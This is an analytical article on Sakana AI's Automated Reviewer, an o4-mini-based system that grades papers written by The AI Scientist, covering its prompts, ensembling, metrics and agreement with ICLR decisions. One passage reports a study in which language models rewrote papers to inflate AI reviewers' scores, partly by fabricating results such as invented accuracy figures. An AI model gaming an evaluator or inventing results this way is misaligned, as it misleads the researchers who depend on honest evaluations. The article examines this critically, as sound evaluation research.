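# Sakana AI's Automated Reviewer: how it judges AI-generated papers and how far its judgments can be trusted

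## What the Automated Reviewer is and why it was built

The Automated Reviewer is a program that reads a machine-learning paper, scores it on the form that human conference reviewers use, and recommends acceptance or rejection. Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo, built it with academics in Oxford, Vancouver and Toronto. It mainly grades papers produced by The AI Scientist, the same team's system for generating ideas, running experiments and writing up the results without human editing. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes both systems. The reviewer runs on o4-mini, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model reviews each paper five times, then is prompted to act as the person who makes the final decision at a conference and merge the five reviews into one verdict.

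The Automated Reviewer agrees with real conference decisions about as often as a second human committee would, but that agreement is limited. Its builders report a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of accepted papers it would accept and the share of rejected papers it would reject) of 69%, compared with 66% for people and 50% for guessing. The human figure comes from a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, whose organisers gave 882 submissions to two separate committees without telling either. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, reported that the committees reached opposite decisions on 23% of the papers. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half. A program can therefore match human performance and still be wrong about many papers. A conference decision also doesn't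 settle whether a paper's claims follow from properly run experiments, which is what a reader of machine-written research most needs to know.

### The system whose papers it grades

The AI Scientist is a chain of prompts and programs around existing commercial language models, and it contains no specially trained model. It works in four phases.

A person names a research area, and a language model proposes directions within it, each with a title, a rationale and a plan of experiments. The system searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and discards any idea too similar to published work. It then writes code, runs the experiments, plots the results and keeps notes in the style of a laboratory journal. To write the paper, it fills in a blank conference template section by section from those notes and plots, and runs up to 20 rounds of literature search to find work to cite.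 The Automated Reviewer then reads the finished paper.

The system runs experiments in two modes. In the template-based mode, researchers supply a small working program, such as one that trains a miniature language model on the works of Shakespeare. The system modifies the program and runs up to five experiments in a row. When one crashes, a coding assistant gets the error message and tries up to four times to fix the code.

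In the template-free mode, the system writes its own starting code and explores many versions of an experiment in parallel, branching from the more promising ones. Lu and colleagues call this a tree search. The search has four stages: a preliminary test of the idea, tuning of the settings, the main experiments, and ablation studies, which remove or change parts of a method to see what each contributes. OpenAI's o3 proposes ideas and criticises code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, and OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the figures and helps to choose which branch to pursue. Producing a paper takes from several hours to more than 15.

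Language models therefore evaluate the work at several points before it reaches the Automated Reviewer. Those earlier evaluations have their own prompts and tasks, and the 69% figure does not measure their quality.

### How a machine-learning conference decides

Computer scientists publish their most prestigious work at conferences, whereas most other sciences use journals. The relevant conferences here are NeurIPS and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The organisers assign each submitted paper to reviewers, usually at least three, who each write an assessment and fill in scores. The Automated Reviewer follows the NeurIPS form, which has scores for soundness, presentation, contribution and the reviewer's confidence, plus an overall score from 1 to 10. Accepted NeurIPS papers have an average overall score of about 6.

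The authors can then reply, and reviewers can change their minds. At ICLR in 2025, the average score rose from 4.78 to 5.14 during this discussion (ICLR, 2025). An area chair, who looks after a batch of papers (14 on average that year), weighs the reviews and replies and writes a meta-review recommending acceptance or rejection. A senior area chair supervises. These people together are the "committee" of the NeurIPS experiment, and o4-mini plays the role of area chair when it merges its five reviews.

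The builders tested their reviewer on ICLR papers because, unlike other large machine-learning conferences, ICLR publishes all its rejected submissions. In 2025, it accepted 3,704 of 11,603 submissions, or 32%.

Workshops are smaller meetings on a single theme, held alongside the main conference. ICLR had 40 of them in 2025. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), workshop papers typically present preliminary findings, and many conference papers begin as workshop papers. Workshops also have a lower bar for acceptance. One 2025 workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB), which focused on the limitations of deep learning, accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The team sent this workshop three papers by The AI Scientist, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Readers of a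 headline could easily confuse acceptance at an ICLR workshop with acceptance at the main conference.

### Why the builders wanted an automatic judge

The AI Scientist can write papers much faster than its makers can find people to read them. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The AI Scientist* that the first version could produce hundreds of papers a week at less than $15 each. A single run took about 50 ideas through the pipeline in about 12 hours on eight graphics processors. The template-free papers cost more. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, who led the academic side, estimated about $140 for one. That is still very little compared with the weeks or months of work a graduate student would need.

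Research on such a system also requires comparisons across many papers. To find out whether a longer search for good experiments improves the result, the team scored 30 papers at each of four search budgets. Three human reviews for each of those 120 papers would have meant 360 reviews, the normal load of roughly 140 ICLR reviewers, for one graph. Sakana AI said it built the tool to evaluate machine-written science at scale "without exhausting human reviewers". A review by the 2024 version cost 25 to 50 cents. A program also applies the same model and prompt to every paper, whereas the human panel changes from one submission to the next.

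Human reviewers were already scarce and have become scarcer. NeurIPS had 9,122 submissions in 2021. By 2025 its main track had 21,575, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Submissions to ICLR grew by 68% between 2025 and 2026, while its pool of reviewers grew by 18% (ICLR fact sheet, 2026). The shortage is at least as bad in computational linguistics, where many conferences share one reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review. Its May 2026 cycle had 17,087 submissions, 10,636 reviewers and only 1,424 area chairs, according to *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026). The January cycle had 10,518 submissions and almost as many area chairs as May's. In response, the service lowered its qualifications for reviewers and required authors with several submissions to review more.

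Meanwhile, language models have begun to do some of the reviewing, though no one decided that they should. The organisers of ICLR 2026 ran two detectors over more than 75,000 reviews and alerted area chairs to those that both flagged as entirely machine-written (ICLR, 2026).

Sakana AI intended its reviewer to grade the system's own papers and return the criticism to the system so that later ideas could build on it, not to remedy the problems above. When it announced the first version in 2024, it warned that reviewers who used the tool for real submissions might "significantly lower review quality" and introduce unwanted biases. It also acknowledged that automatic paper-writing could add to reviewers' workload. In the 2024 experiments, the team skipped this feedback and generated ideas without waiting for reviews of earlier papers, because that was faster, and saw no fall in the average score.

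### Who built it, and when

The reviewer has existed in two versions. The first appeared in the August 2024 preprint, together with the template-based AI Scientist. It ran on GPT-4o, and the team tested it on 500 ICLR 2022 submissions. The template-free mode and the workshop experiment followed in 2025, with a technical report and public code on 7 April. *Nature* received the combined paper on 8 July 2025, accepted it on 11 February 2026 and published it online on 25 March 2026. By then the team had replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini and tested the reviewer on papers from more years, including 2025 papers that could not have been in its training data.

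Three people did most of the work on the reviewer. Robert Lange conceived and coded core parts of it, Cong Lu coded other core parts, and Shengran Hu tested its accuracy. All three also worked on The AI Scientist. The paper's declaration of competing interests lists six of its eight authors, including these three, as employees of or consultants for Sakana AI. Clune, the principal investigator, takes no payment from the company. He declares affiliations with the Vector Institute in Toronto and with Google DeepMind, and states that the project has no connection to DeepMind. Funding came from Schmidt Futures, the Canadian research council NSERC, the Vector Institute, the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme and a private donor.

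The people who built the Automated Reviewer also built the system that writes the papers it reviews, and most of them have ties to a company that benefits if those papers score well. I would not infer misconduct from this arrangement, since it is common in machine learning and they disclosed it.

The reviewer's code and the decisions its judgments are compared with are both public, so outsiders can check the result. But because the builders were testing their own system, independent tests are stronger evidence than theirs.

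In October 2026 Sakana AI released a successor to The AI Scientist. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system, which is built around coding agents, programs that write, run and correct code with little supervision. The same month, King and Worthington (2026) reported in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI-written reviews were better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. They studied the quality of written reviews, which is a different task from predicting a conference's decisions. But the published results for the Automated Reviewer are for a 2025 model, and a newer one might do better.

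### Three jobs for a reviewer

An automated reviewer can judge a single paper, choose among several, or measure progress across many. Doing one of these well is weak evidence that it can do the others, because different errors matter for each.

Judging a single paper means deciding whether it is good enough, and any kind of error can change that decision. A reviewer that scores every paper a point too high will accept some that should be rejected, and random variation can change the outcome for a borderline paper. Human reviewers also struggle with borderline papers. When NeurIPS asked committee members about papers on which its two committees had disagreed, 48% of the answers were that the paper could have gone either way.

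Choosing among papers requires only that the better ones score higher, so adding the same extra point to every score does no harm. Picking the top scores from a large set of papers is risky, because some will be high through luck or polish. This selection would matter most in a system that builds on its own best results. In UBC Science's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026), Hu described such self-improvement as one of the most exciting directions for the project.

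Measuring progress means comparing average scores between large groups of papers, such as those written by older and newer language models. Random errors largely cancel in the averages, and a constant bias doesn't affect the comparison, but an error that changes with the model writing the papers distorts it. If newer models write smoother prose and the reviewer rewards smooth prose, the average will rise even if the experiments are no better. The builders rely on such comparisons for their most far-reaching claim, inferring from rising scores that future versions of The AI Scientist will be "substantially more capable".

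## How the reviewer turns a paper into a verdict

Each verdict takes six calls to o4-mini, five for the reviews and one to merge them. Apart from the model, the Automated Reviewer consists of a few short prompts, a conference review form and a program that extracts text from a PDF. The wording of the prompts strongly affects the verdicts. In the builders' tests, adding one sentence cut the share of rejected papers that the reviewer would accept from 45% to 18%, while a different sentence raised it to 88%.

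### What the model reads

PyMuPDF, a free software library, extracts the raw text from the PDF. The model gets the abstract, body, captions and references, but no images. Tables and equations lose much of their layout.

The model receives two prompts. The first is a single sentence telling it that it is an AI researcher reviewing a paper "submitted to a prestigious ML [machine learning] venue". The second contains the NeurIPS 2022 reviewer guidelines, the review form and the paper. It still includes the conference's standard notice that reviews will become public after the decisions, although most of The AI Scientist's papers never go to a conference. It also has a slot for examples of human reviews, which the final version leaves empty.

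The role sentence makes the model score every paper as a submission to a leading conference, including papers that The AI Scientist wrote for a workshop. It contains no instruction about how strict to be.

### What the model writes

The model returns its review in JSON, a format of labelled fields that other programs can read. The text fields contain a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions for the authors, limitations and any ethical concerns. In the numeric fields, the model rates soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), and its own confidence from 1 to 5. It also gives the paper an overall score on a ten-point scale, where 4 means "borderline reject", 5 "borderline accept" and 6 "weak accept". The last field contains the decision, accept or reject.

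A complete review that Lu and colleagues published in 2024 shows how these fields fit together. The 2024 reviewer, which used nearly the same form, assessed "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", a paper by The AI Scientist. The paper proposed splitting a small generative model into two branches, one for overall shape and one for fine detail, and tested the idea on two-dimensional toy data. The reviewer gave it 3 each for soundness, presentation and contribution, and 5 overall, with a confidence of 4 and a decision of "Reject".

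On the NeurIPS form, a 5 leans towards acceptance, so the score conflicted with the decision. This can happen because the two are separate fields. The builders report 69% balanced accuracy for the decisions, but they base their claim that AI-written papers are improving on the overall scores. A reviewer could be reasonably good at making decisions and worse at assigning scores, or the reverse.

The same review also includes a complaint that the paper doesn't clearly explain its "autoencoder aggregator" and a question about how different types of aggregator would affect the results. The code that Lu and colleagues printed for this paper has two branches and a small network that weights them, but no autoencoder. The model may have invented the component or taken it from the 2024 prompt's example review, which was about a different paper. Most of the other complaints were reasonable, such as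 those about the large amount of computing required and the narrow choice of datasets.

### Five reviews and an area chair

The five reviewers are all o4-mini with the same prompt, and none has its own speciality. Their reviews can still differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. Collecting several answers this way is called ensembling.

The model acting as area chair is prompted to write a single meta-review in the same format as the five reviews. Its prompt includes the instruction "Be critical and cautious in your decision", along with instructions to find consensus and respect every reviewer's opinion.

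The published version of this prompt contains the five reviews and the NeurIPS guidelines, but not the paper. The model therefore can't settle a disagreement by checking the paper, as a human area chair could. If three of the five reviews misread a table, the model can only compare them with the other two. The Automated Reviewer also lacks the authors' reply and the discussion that precede a human decision.

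The call for caution did not appear to produce more rejections in the builders' tests. The reviewer accepted about 59% of papers whether it used a single review or five reviews and an area chair.

### What the reviewer never sees

The Automated Reviewer does not have access to the code or the experiment logs. Lu and colleagues withheld both to allow a fair comparison with human reviewers, who typically judge the finished paper, but suggest that adding the logs could improve later versions.

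Judging from the paper alone makes sense for predicting conference decisions. It is harder to defend for grading The AI Scientist, because the builders could supply every log and line of code. Some errors can't be detected without them. The dual-scale paper, for example, stated that its experiments ran on Nvidia V100 chips. The AI Scientist had no information about which chips it was using, and they were in fact H100s. Nothing in the text would reveal this error, or more serious ones in how a program splits its data or computes a result.

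The reviewer doesn't search the literature. It judges originality from what o4-mini learned in training, so a paper could repeat a result published after the model's knowledge cutoff and still look new. The AI Scientist searches Semantic Scholar when it generates ideas, which gives some protection.

The reviewer reads only text, so it can't see a paper's figures. Papers by The AI Scientist sometimes have figures that fail to display, or the same figure in both the main text and the appendix. The reviewer might detect a repeated caption, but it can't check whether a graph supports the sentence describing it. Another model, GPT-4o, has usually inspected the figures earlier, while the system was writing the paper.

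### How the builders chose this version

Lu and colleagues tested 13 configurations of the reviewer against ICLR decisions. They compared single reviews by four models, then used o4-mini to vary the wording of the role prompt, the use of a few common techniques and the number of reviews.

The table gives two error rates alongside balanced accuracy. The false positive rate is the share of rejected papers that the reviewer would accept, and the false negative rate is the share of accepted papers that it would reject. The first row shows the human result from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, which used different papers.

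| Configuration | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| o4-mini, basic prompt | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| o4-mini, accept when unsure | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| o4-mini, reject when unsure | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
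| o4-mini, reads figures | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| o4-mini, one self-reflection | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| o4-mini, two self-reflections | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| o4-mini, one example review | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| o4-mini, two example reviews | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| o4-mini, three reviews merged | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| o4-mini, five reviews merged (chosen) | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

The four models differ widely in strictness. Given the same prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 74% of the papers that ICLR rejected, while GPT-4o rejected 88% of the papers that ICLR accepted. GPT-4o still had slightly higher plain accuracy than o4-mini, 68% against 65%. ICLR had rejected 65% of the test papers, so plain accuracy favors a reviewer that rejects almost everything, an advantage that balanced accuracy removes.

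This comparison probably exaggerates o4-mini's lead. The builders appear to have used each model's decisions without adjusting the threshold for acceptance, which penalises a model that ranks papers sensibly but accepts too many or too few. In the 2024 tests, adjusting the threshold raised GPT-4o's balanced accuracy from 0.60 to 0.65, but a gain of that size would not close the 0.18 gap between GPT-4o and o4-mini.

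Most of the added techniques made little difference. Self-reflection, in which the model tries to improve its own review, changed balanced accuracy by at most 0.02. Giving the model one example review raised balanced accuracy by 0.01, and giving it two lowered it by 0.04.

Letting the model read figures also brought no gain. The versions with and without figures perform about equally on every measure except the F1 score, where one published result looks like a misprint. F1 combines the share of the reviewer's acceptances that are correct with the share of accepted papers it finds. Lu and colleagues list an F1 of 0.46 for the version that reads figures and 0.62 for the basic version. But the error rates in the same row as the 0.46 imply an F1 of about 0.64, so the digits may be swapped. The results suggest that o4-mini can predict decisions about as well from text alone, though figures may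 still matter for finding errors.

### How one sentence changes the verdict

The only change in each of the two alternative prompts was an added instruction for when the model was unsure. One encouraged it to accept the paper, and the other encouraged it to reject.

In a sample of 100 papers with the same proportions as the test set, ICLR would have accepted 35 and rejected 65. With the basic prompt, o4-mini would accept about 59, made up of 30 that ICLR accepted and 29 that it rejected. It would accept about 92 if told to accept when unsure, and about 32, close to ICLR's 35, if told to reject when unsure.

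The basic prompt and the stricter one have almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.72 and 0.73, so the extra sentence in the stricter prompt apparently didn't make the model much better at telling the two groups apart. It made the model wrongly accept fewer papers and wrongly reject more. An "accept" from the Automated Reviewer therefore depends on its builders' choice of wording as well as on the paper, and the verdict on a single paper is hard to interpret without knowing that wording.

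The stricter version came closest to the human pattern of errors. Its false positive rate was 0.18, against 0.17 for the human committee, and its false negative rate was 0.41, against 0.52. Its plain accuracy was 74%, against 73% for people and 65% for the basic prompt. Lu and colleagues nevertheless kept the basic prompt because they concluded that neither added instruction brought a meaningful improvement, which is correct for balanced accuracy.

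But balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, and the reviewer's main job is to grade machine-written papers. Someone looking for the ones that deserve attention should worry more about accepting bad papers than rejecting good ones, since The AI Scientist can easily produce more papers. The conference accepted only about half of the papers that the reviewer accepted with the basic prompt, and about 64% of those it accepted with the stricter one. The builders didn't report a test that combined the stricter prompt with five reviews, so it's unclear whether that would have worked better.

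The basic prompt's leniency matters less when the builders compare large groups of papers, provided that it is the same for each group.

### Why 0.77 became 0.69

The chosen version had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 in these tests but 0.69 in the main validation on ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024, a difference that could arise without any change to the reviewer.

The tests were small. The 0.77 has an error margin of 0.11, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.88. A test on roughly 50 to 80 papers would typically give a margin that wide. The main validation had a margin of 0.04 and used 698 papers for its comparison with people.

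The way Lu and colleagues calculated balanced accuracy added more noise. They randomly discarded papers from the larger group until accepted and rejected papers were equal in number. With so few papers, the result depends noticeably on which ones remain. Calculating balanced accuracy directly from the two error rates in the table, without discarding any papers, gives about 0.75 instead of 0.77 for five reviews, and about 0.71 instead of 0.66 for three. The odd pattern in which three reviews do worse than one, and five do much better, then mostly disappears.

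Choosing the highest-scoring version can also inflate its score. When several versions are about equally good, the one that scores highest in a small test has usually had some luck and tends to score lower when tested again. The nine versions of o4-mini without the "accept when unsure" prompt averaged 0.71. If all nine were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 0.08 too high on average. Their errors were probably not independent, because the versions presumably reviewed the same papers, so the inflation should be smaller, but it could still explain much of the drop.

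The error rates were also similar. In the main validation, the five-review version had a false positive rate of 0.45 and a false negative rate of 0.17. In the small tests, a single review had rates of 0.45 and 0.15. Lu and colleagues chose five reviews because only that version improved every measure over the basic one, but the larger sample gives little reason to think that the ensemble is more accurate than one review. Comparing the two directly on the 1,000 validation papers would show whether it is.

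### The 2024 reviewer

The first version had more parts and used a weaker model, GPT-4o. The model wrote each review with one example to imitate, then had up to five rounds of reflection to improve it. In these rounds, it was prompted to check the review's accuracy and soundness, but also to "stick to the spirit of the original review" unless there were glaring problems. Five such reviews then went to a model acting as area chair.

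The 2024 role prompt was also stricter. It told the model to be critical and cautious, and to give bad scores and reject a paper if it was bad or the model was unsure. GPT-4o applied these instructions too strictly. On 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022, it would have accepted only 4% of the papers the conference rejected, but it would also have rejected 76% of those the conference accepted.

Lu and colleagues corrected for this by ignoring the model's decision and counting an overall score of 6 or higher as an acceptance. The false positive rate rose to 31% and the false negative rate fell to 39%. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.65, close to the human reviewers' 0.66, while accuracy fell from 70% to 66%. Of the preprint's main results, the 70% accuracy therefore comes from the model's own decisions, and the near-human balanced accuracy comes from the cut-off at 6.

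The same strict wording did not make Claude 3.5 Sonnet strict. It accepted 95% of the rejected papers, so the builders had to raise its acceptance cut-off to 8. Because the same prompt can affect models differently, anyone who replaces o4-mini with a newer model would need to test the strictness again.

The preprint also found a correlation of only 0.14 between the overall scores that two human reviewers gave the same paper, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The 2024 automated reviewer's score had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score. Lu and colleagues took this as a sign that the program agrees with the average reviewer more closely than human reviewers agree with one another.

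However, the comparison favours the program, because an average of several people's scores is less noisy than one person's and so easier to match. If any two reviewers correlate at 0.14, a single human should correlate at about 0.21 with the average of three others and about 0.24 with the average of four. By that standard, the 2024 reviewer did slightly worse than a typical human.

Early tests of the reviewer's individual parts gave almost the opposite result to later tests. With GPT-4o, self-reflection and the example review each added about two percentage points of accuracy. Ensembling did not improve accuracy substantially, though the builders noted that it can make results steadier across repeated runs. With o4-mini, they dropped reflection and examples and kept the ensemble.

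One possible reason is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The 2024 reviewer ran at a very low temperature of 0.1, so its five reviews of a paper were probably near-copies. o4-mini generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which may make its reviews differ more. It is also possible that the ensemble doesn't improve accuracy in either version and the later result was luck.

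### How independent are five samples?

Several reviews are better than one only if the reviewers make different mistakes, so that one may catch a flaw another overlooks. The Automated Reviewer does something close to asking the same person five times, which is less useful.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, measured how similar AI reviews are to one another. They had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, and compared the results with the human reviews. They converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, then calculated how closely the lists matched, with a score of 1 being a perfect match.

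AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews. Much of the human similarity came from summarising the same paper. When the researchers kept only the weaknesses and questions, the human figure fell to 0.66, while the AI figure fell only to 0.84. The AI reviewers also reused phrases across unrelated papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, whereas no phrase appeared in more than 1% of a large sample of human reviews.

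Baumann and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the measure. Two reviews can use similar language but make different criticisms. They also gave both models a single fixed prompt, which may have made the reviews more alike than AI reviews in general. The second limit is no reason to discount the result for the Automated Reviewer, which also uses a fixed prompt and only one model.

Scores showed the same pattern. GPT-5.1's scores correlated with Claude's at 0.49, while those of pairs of human reviewers in the sample correlated at 0.14. GPT-5.1 and Claude come from different companies, so five samples from one model would probably agree even more.

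If five AI scores correlate with one another at 0.49, a standard formula gives a correlation of about 0.83 between their average and the average of a second such panel. For five humans at 0.14, the figure is about 0.45, so the AI panel would be much more repeatable. But averaging removes only the errors that differ between reviews, and any error all five share stays in the verdict.

Good judges tend to agree with one another, so high agreement alone isn't evidence of error. GPT-5.1's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with those of individual human reviewers, higher than the humans' correlation with each other. Claude's scores had a correlation of only 0.12. These figures are rough because they come from 60 papers, but they suggest that AI reviewers agree at least partly because their scores reflect what people value in a paper.

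AI reviewers share some of this weakness. Baumann and colleagues also asked language models to rewrite the 60 papers in response to AI reviews, without new experiments. They tried four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on the ten-point scale, and every reviewing model raised more scores than it lowered. The rewritten papers had many more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and more emphatic words, such as "strong" and "robust".

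Some of the gain could come from clearer writing, which a reviewer may fairly reward. But the researchers examined five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point and found mostly changes of style, along with some fabrication, including a new section of invented accuracy figures in one paper. If a rewrite can raise the scores that three different models give, it will probably raise all five samples from o4-mini, and the area chair will then receive five reviews that agree.

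Mixing models would make the panel more varied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o erred in opposite directions in the builders' tests, so each might have corrected some of the other's mistakes. Lu and colleagues reported no test of a mixed panel. The correlation of 0.49 between GPT-5.1 and Claude suggests that even a mixed panel would be less diverse than a human one.

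## How often it agrees with conference decisions

The Automated Reviewer agreed with ICLR's decision on 65% of a sample of papers from 2017 to 2024, and on 63% of a sample from 2025. It accepted about five in six of the papers that ICLR accepted, but also about half of those that ICLR rejected. These figures probably overstate its ability, because the accepted papers in the test were final versions revised after review, while the rejected ones were original submissions.

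### The test papers

Lu and colleagues checked the Automated Reviewer against a public dataset of ICLR decisions. González-Márquez and Kobak compiled the dataset for *Learning representations of learning representations* (2024) from OpenReview, the website that handles ICLR's submissions and publishes its reviews. It covers 24,445 submissions from 2017 to 2024, with their titles, abstracts, reviewers' scores and decisions. It doesn't include the papers, so anyone testing an automated reviewer has to get the PDFs separately.

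The builders tested the reviewer on 1,000 papers from those years and on a second set from 2025, after o4-mini's knowledge cutoff. They don't give the size of the 2025 set, but their other figures imply about 1,000 papers. For one statistical test, they cut each set down to equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. This left 876 papers from 2025, so 438 had been accepted. ICLR had accepted 44% of the full 2025 set, which puts its size at about 1,000. The same calculation for the older set, which was cut to 698 papers and had a 35% acceptance rate, also gives about 1,000, matching its known size.

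Both shares are higher than ICLR's usual acceptance rate. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), which uses a later release of the same dataset, gives annual rates of 26% to 33% for 2017 to 2025. Withdrawals probably explain the difference, because authors can withdraw a paper after poor reviews, and a set of only accepted and rejected papers leaves those out. ICLR accepted 3,704 papers in 2025. If that were 44% of the papers that received a decision, about 8,400 papers would have received one and the other 3,200 or so submissions would not.

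### Six measures of agreement

Suppose a conference accepts 30 of 100 papers, and an automated reviewer accepts 24 of those 30 and 21 of the 70 that the conference rejected. Five of the six measures that Lu and colleagues report are calculated directly from counts like these.

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all papers on which reviewer and conference agree | (24 + 49) / 100 = 0.73 |
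| False positive rate | Share of rejected papers that the reviewer would accept | 21 / 70 = 0.30 |
| False negative rate | Share of accepted papers that the reviewer would reject | 6 / 30 = 0.20 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the shares judged correctly in the two groups | (0.80 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.75 |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision (24 / 45 = 0.53) and recall (24 / 30 = 0.80) | 0.64 |

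Precision is the share of the reviewer's acceptances that are correct, and recall is the share of accepted papers that it also accepts. Their harmonic mean, a kind of average, is low if either one is low.

Plain accuracy overrates a program that rejects every paper, which would score 0.70 in the example, almost as high as the reviewer's 0.73. F1 instead overrates a program that accepts every paper, which would score 0.46. Balanced accuracy is 0.50 for both programs.

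The sixth measure, AUC ("area under the curve"), shows how well a reviewer ranks papers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper gets a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. If two accepted papers score 7 and 5 and two rejected ones score 6 and 3, the accepted paper scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Adding a point to every score would leave the ranking unchanged, so being lenient in this way doesn't lower a reviewer's AUC.

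### The results

Lu and colleagues report these results for the Automated Reviewer, with 95% error margins:

| Measure | 2017–2024 papers | 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.69 ± 0.04 | 0.66 ± 0.03 |
| Accuracy | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.63 ± 0.09 |
| F1 score | 0.62 ± 0.09 | 0.67 ± 0.09 |
| AUC | 0.69 ± 0.09 | 0.65 ± 0.10 |
| False positive rate | 0.45 ± 0.10 | 0.52 ± 0.10 |
| False negative rate | 0.17 ± 0.08 | 0.17 ± 0.07 |

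Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the rejected papers that the reviewer judged correctly and the accepted papers that it judged correctly. For the older papers, these were 55% and 83%, which average 69%. For the 2025 papers, they were 48% and 83%, which average just under 66%.

Combining the error rates with the accept shares gives the number of papers of each kind in a typical 100:

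| Per 100 papers | 2017–2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR accepted | 35 | 44 |
| The Automated Reviewer would accept | 58 | 66 |
| Both accept | 29 | 37 |
| Only the Automated Reviewer accepts | 29 | 29 |
| Only ICLR accepts | 6 | 7 |
| Both reject | 36 | 27 |

The reviewer is more lenient than ICLR, though the paper doesn't draw attention to this. It would accept 58% of the older papers, when ICLR accepted 35%, and 66% of the 2025 papers, when ICLR accepted 44%. A conference that followed its recommendations would accept about one and a half times as many papers.

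The reviewer's rejections are more reliable than its acceptances. ICLR had rejected 86% of the older papers that the reviewer rejected, but had accepted only half of those the reviewer accepted. For the 2025 papers, the figures were 78% and 56%. The reviewer would therefore work better as a first filter to remove weak papers than as a way to certify good ones.

The reviewer's plain accuracy on the older papers is 65%, the same as a program would get by rejecting everything, so accuracy alone is no evidence of skill on this set. On the 2025 papers, its accuracy is 63%, compared with 56% for such a program.

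The F1 score rose from 0.62 to 0.67 even though the reviewer made more errors on the 2025 papers. F1 tends to rise when a set contains more accepted papers, because any given acceptance is then more likely to be right. Accepting every paper would have scored 0.52 on the older set and 0.61 on the 2025 set, so the reviewer's lead over that strategy shrank. Lu and colleagues list the F1 score for rejecting every paper, which is zero, but not the higher score for accepting every paper.

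The AUC figures appear to add no information. Lu and colleagues define AUC as a measure of ranking across all possible score thresholds, but their figures match an AUC calculated from only the accept or reject decisions. An AUC calculated that way always equals the average of two shares, the accepted papers judged correctly and the rejected papers judged correctly. That average is 0.69 for the older papers and 0.655 for the 2025 papers. The 2024 preprint has the same pattern. When Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's own decisions with a cut-off at a score of 6, its AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.65, but changing the cut-off can't change an AUC calculated across all thresholds.

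The published validation covers only the reviewer's decisions, although the claim that AI-written papers are improving rests on its overall scores. An AUC based on those scores would have tested whether accepted papers tend to score higher than rejected ones.

The published error margins are also probably too wide. A test on 1,000 papers should give a margin of about 0.03 for accuracy, but the published margin is 0.10, which is what about 90 papers would give. Lu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their error rates give the same balanced accuracy that they calculated on 698 and 876 papers, so the rates probably come from the full sets.

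### Could the model have remembered the decisions?

OpenReview publishes ICLR's decisions next to the papers, and o4-mini's training data may have included them. Accepted papers also appear in the conference proceedings and in other papers' reference lists. If the training data included a paper's decision, or many citations to the paper, the model might match the decision without judging the paper's quality, a problem researchers call contamination. A new paper by The AI Scientist would not be in the training data, so contamination would make the reviewer look more accurate in validation than it would be in use.

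The 2025 papers provide a check for contamination, because o4-mini could not have seen the decisions on them. Balanced accuracy fell from 69% to 66% on these papers. Lu and colleagues conclude that contamination may exist but had "at most, a minimal effect".

They may well be right, but the comparison isn't precise enough to show it. With 698 and 876 papers, the fall of 3 percentage points has a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so the true change could be anything from a slight rise to a fall of almost 8 points.

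The errors provide some evidence against memorisation. The reviewer still rejected 17% of the papers the conferences had accepted, but it accepted 52% of those they had rejected, up from 45%. If it had been relying on remembered decisions, its judgment of accepted papers should have worsened at least as much, because accepted papers leave more traces for a model to learn from.

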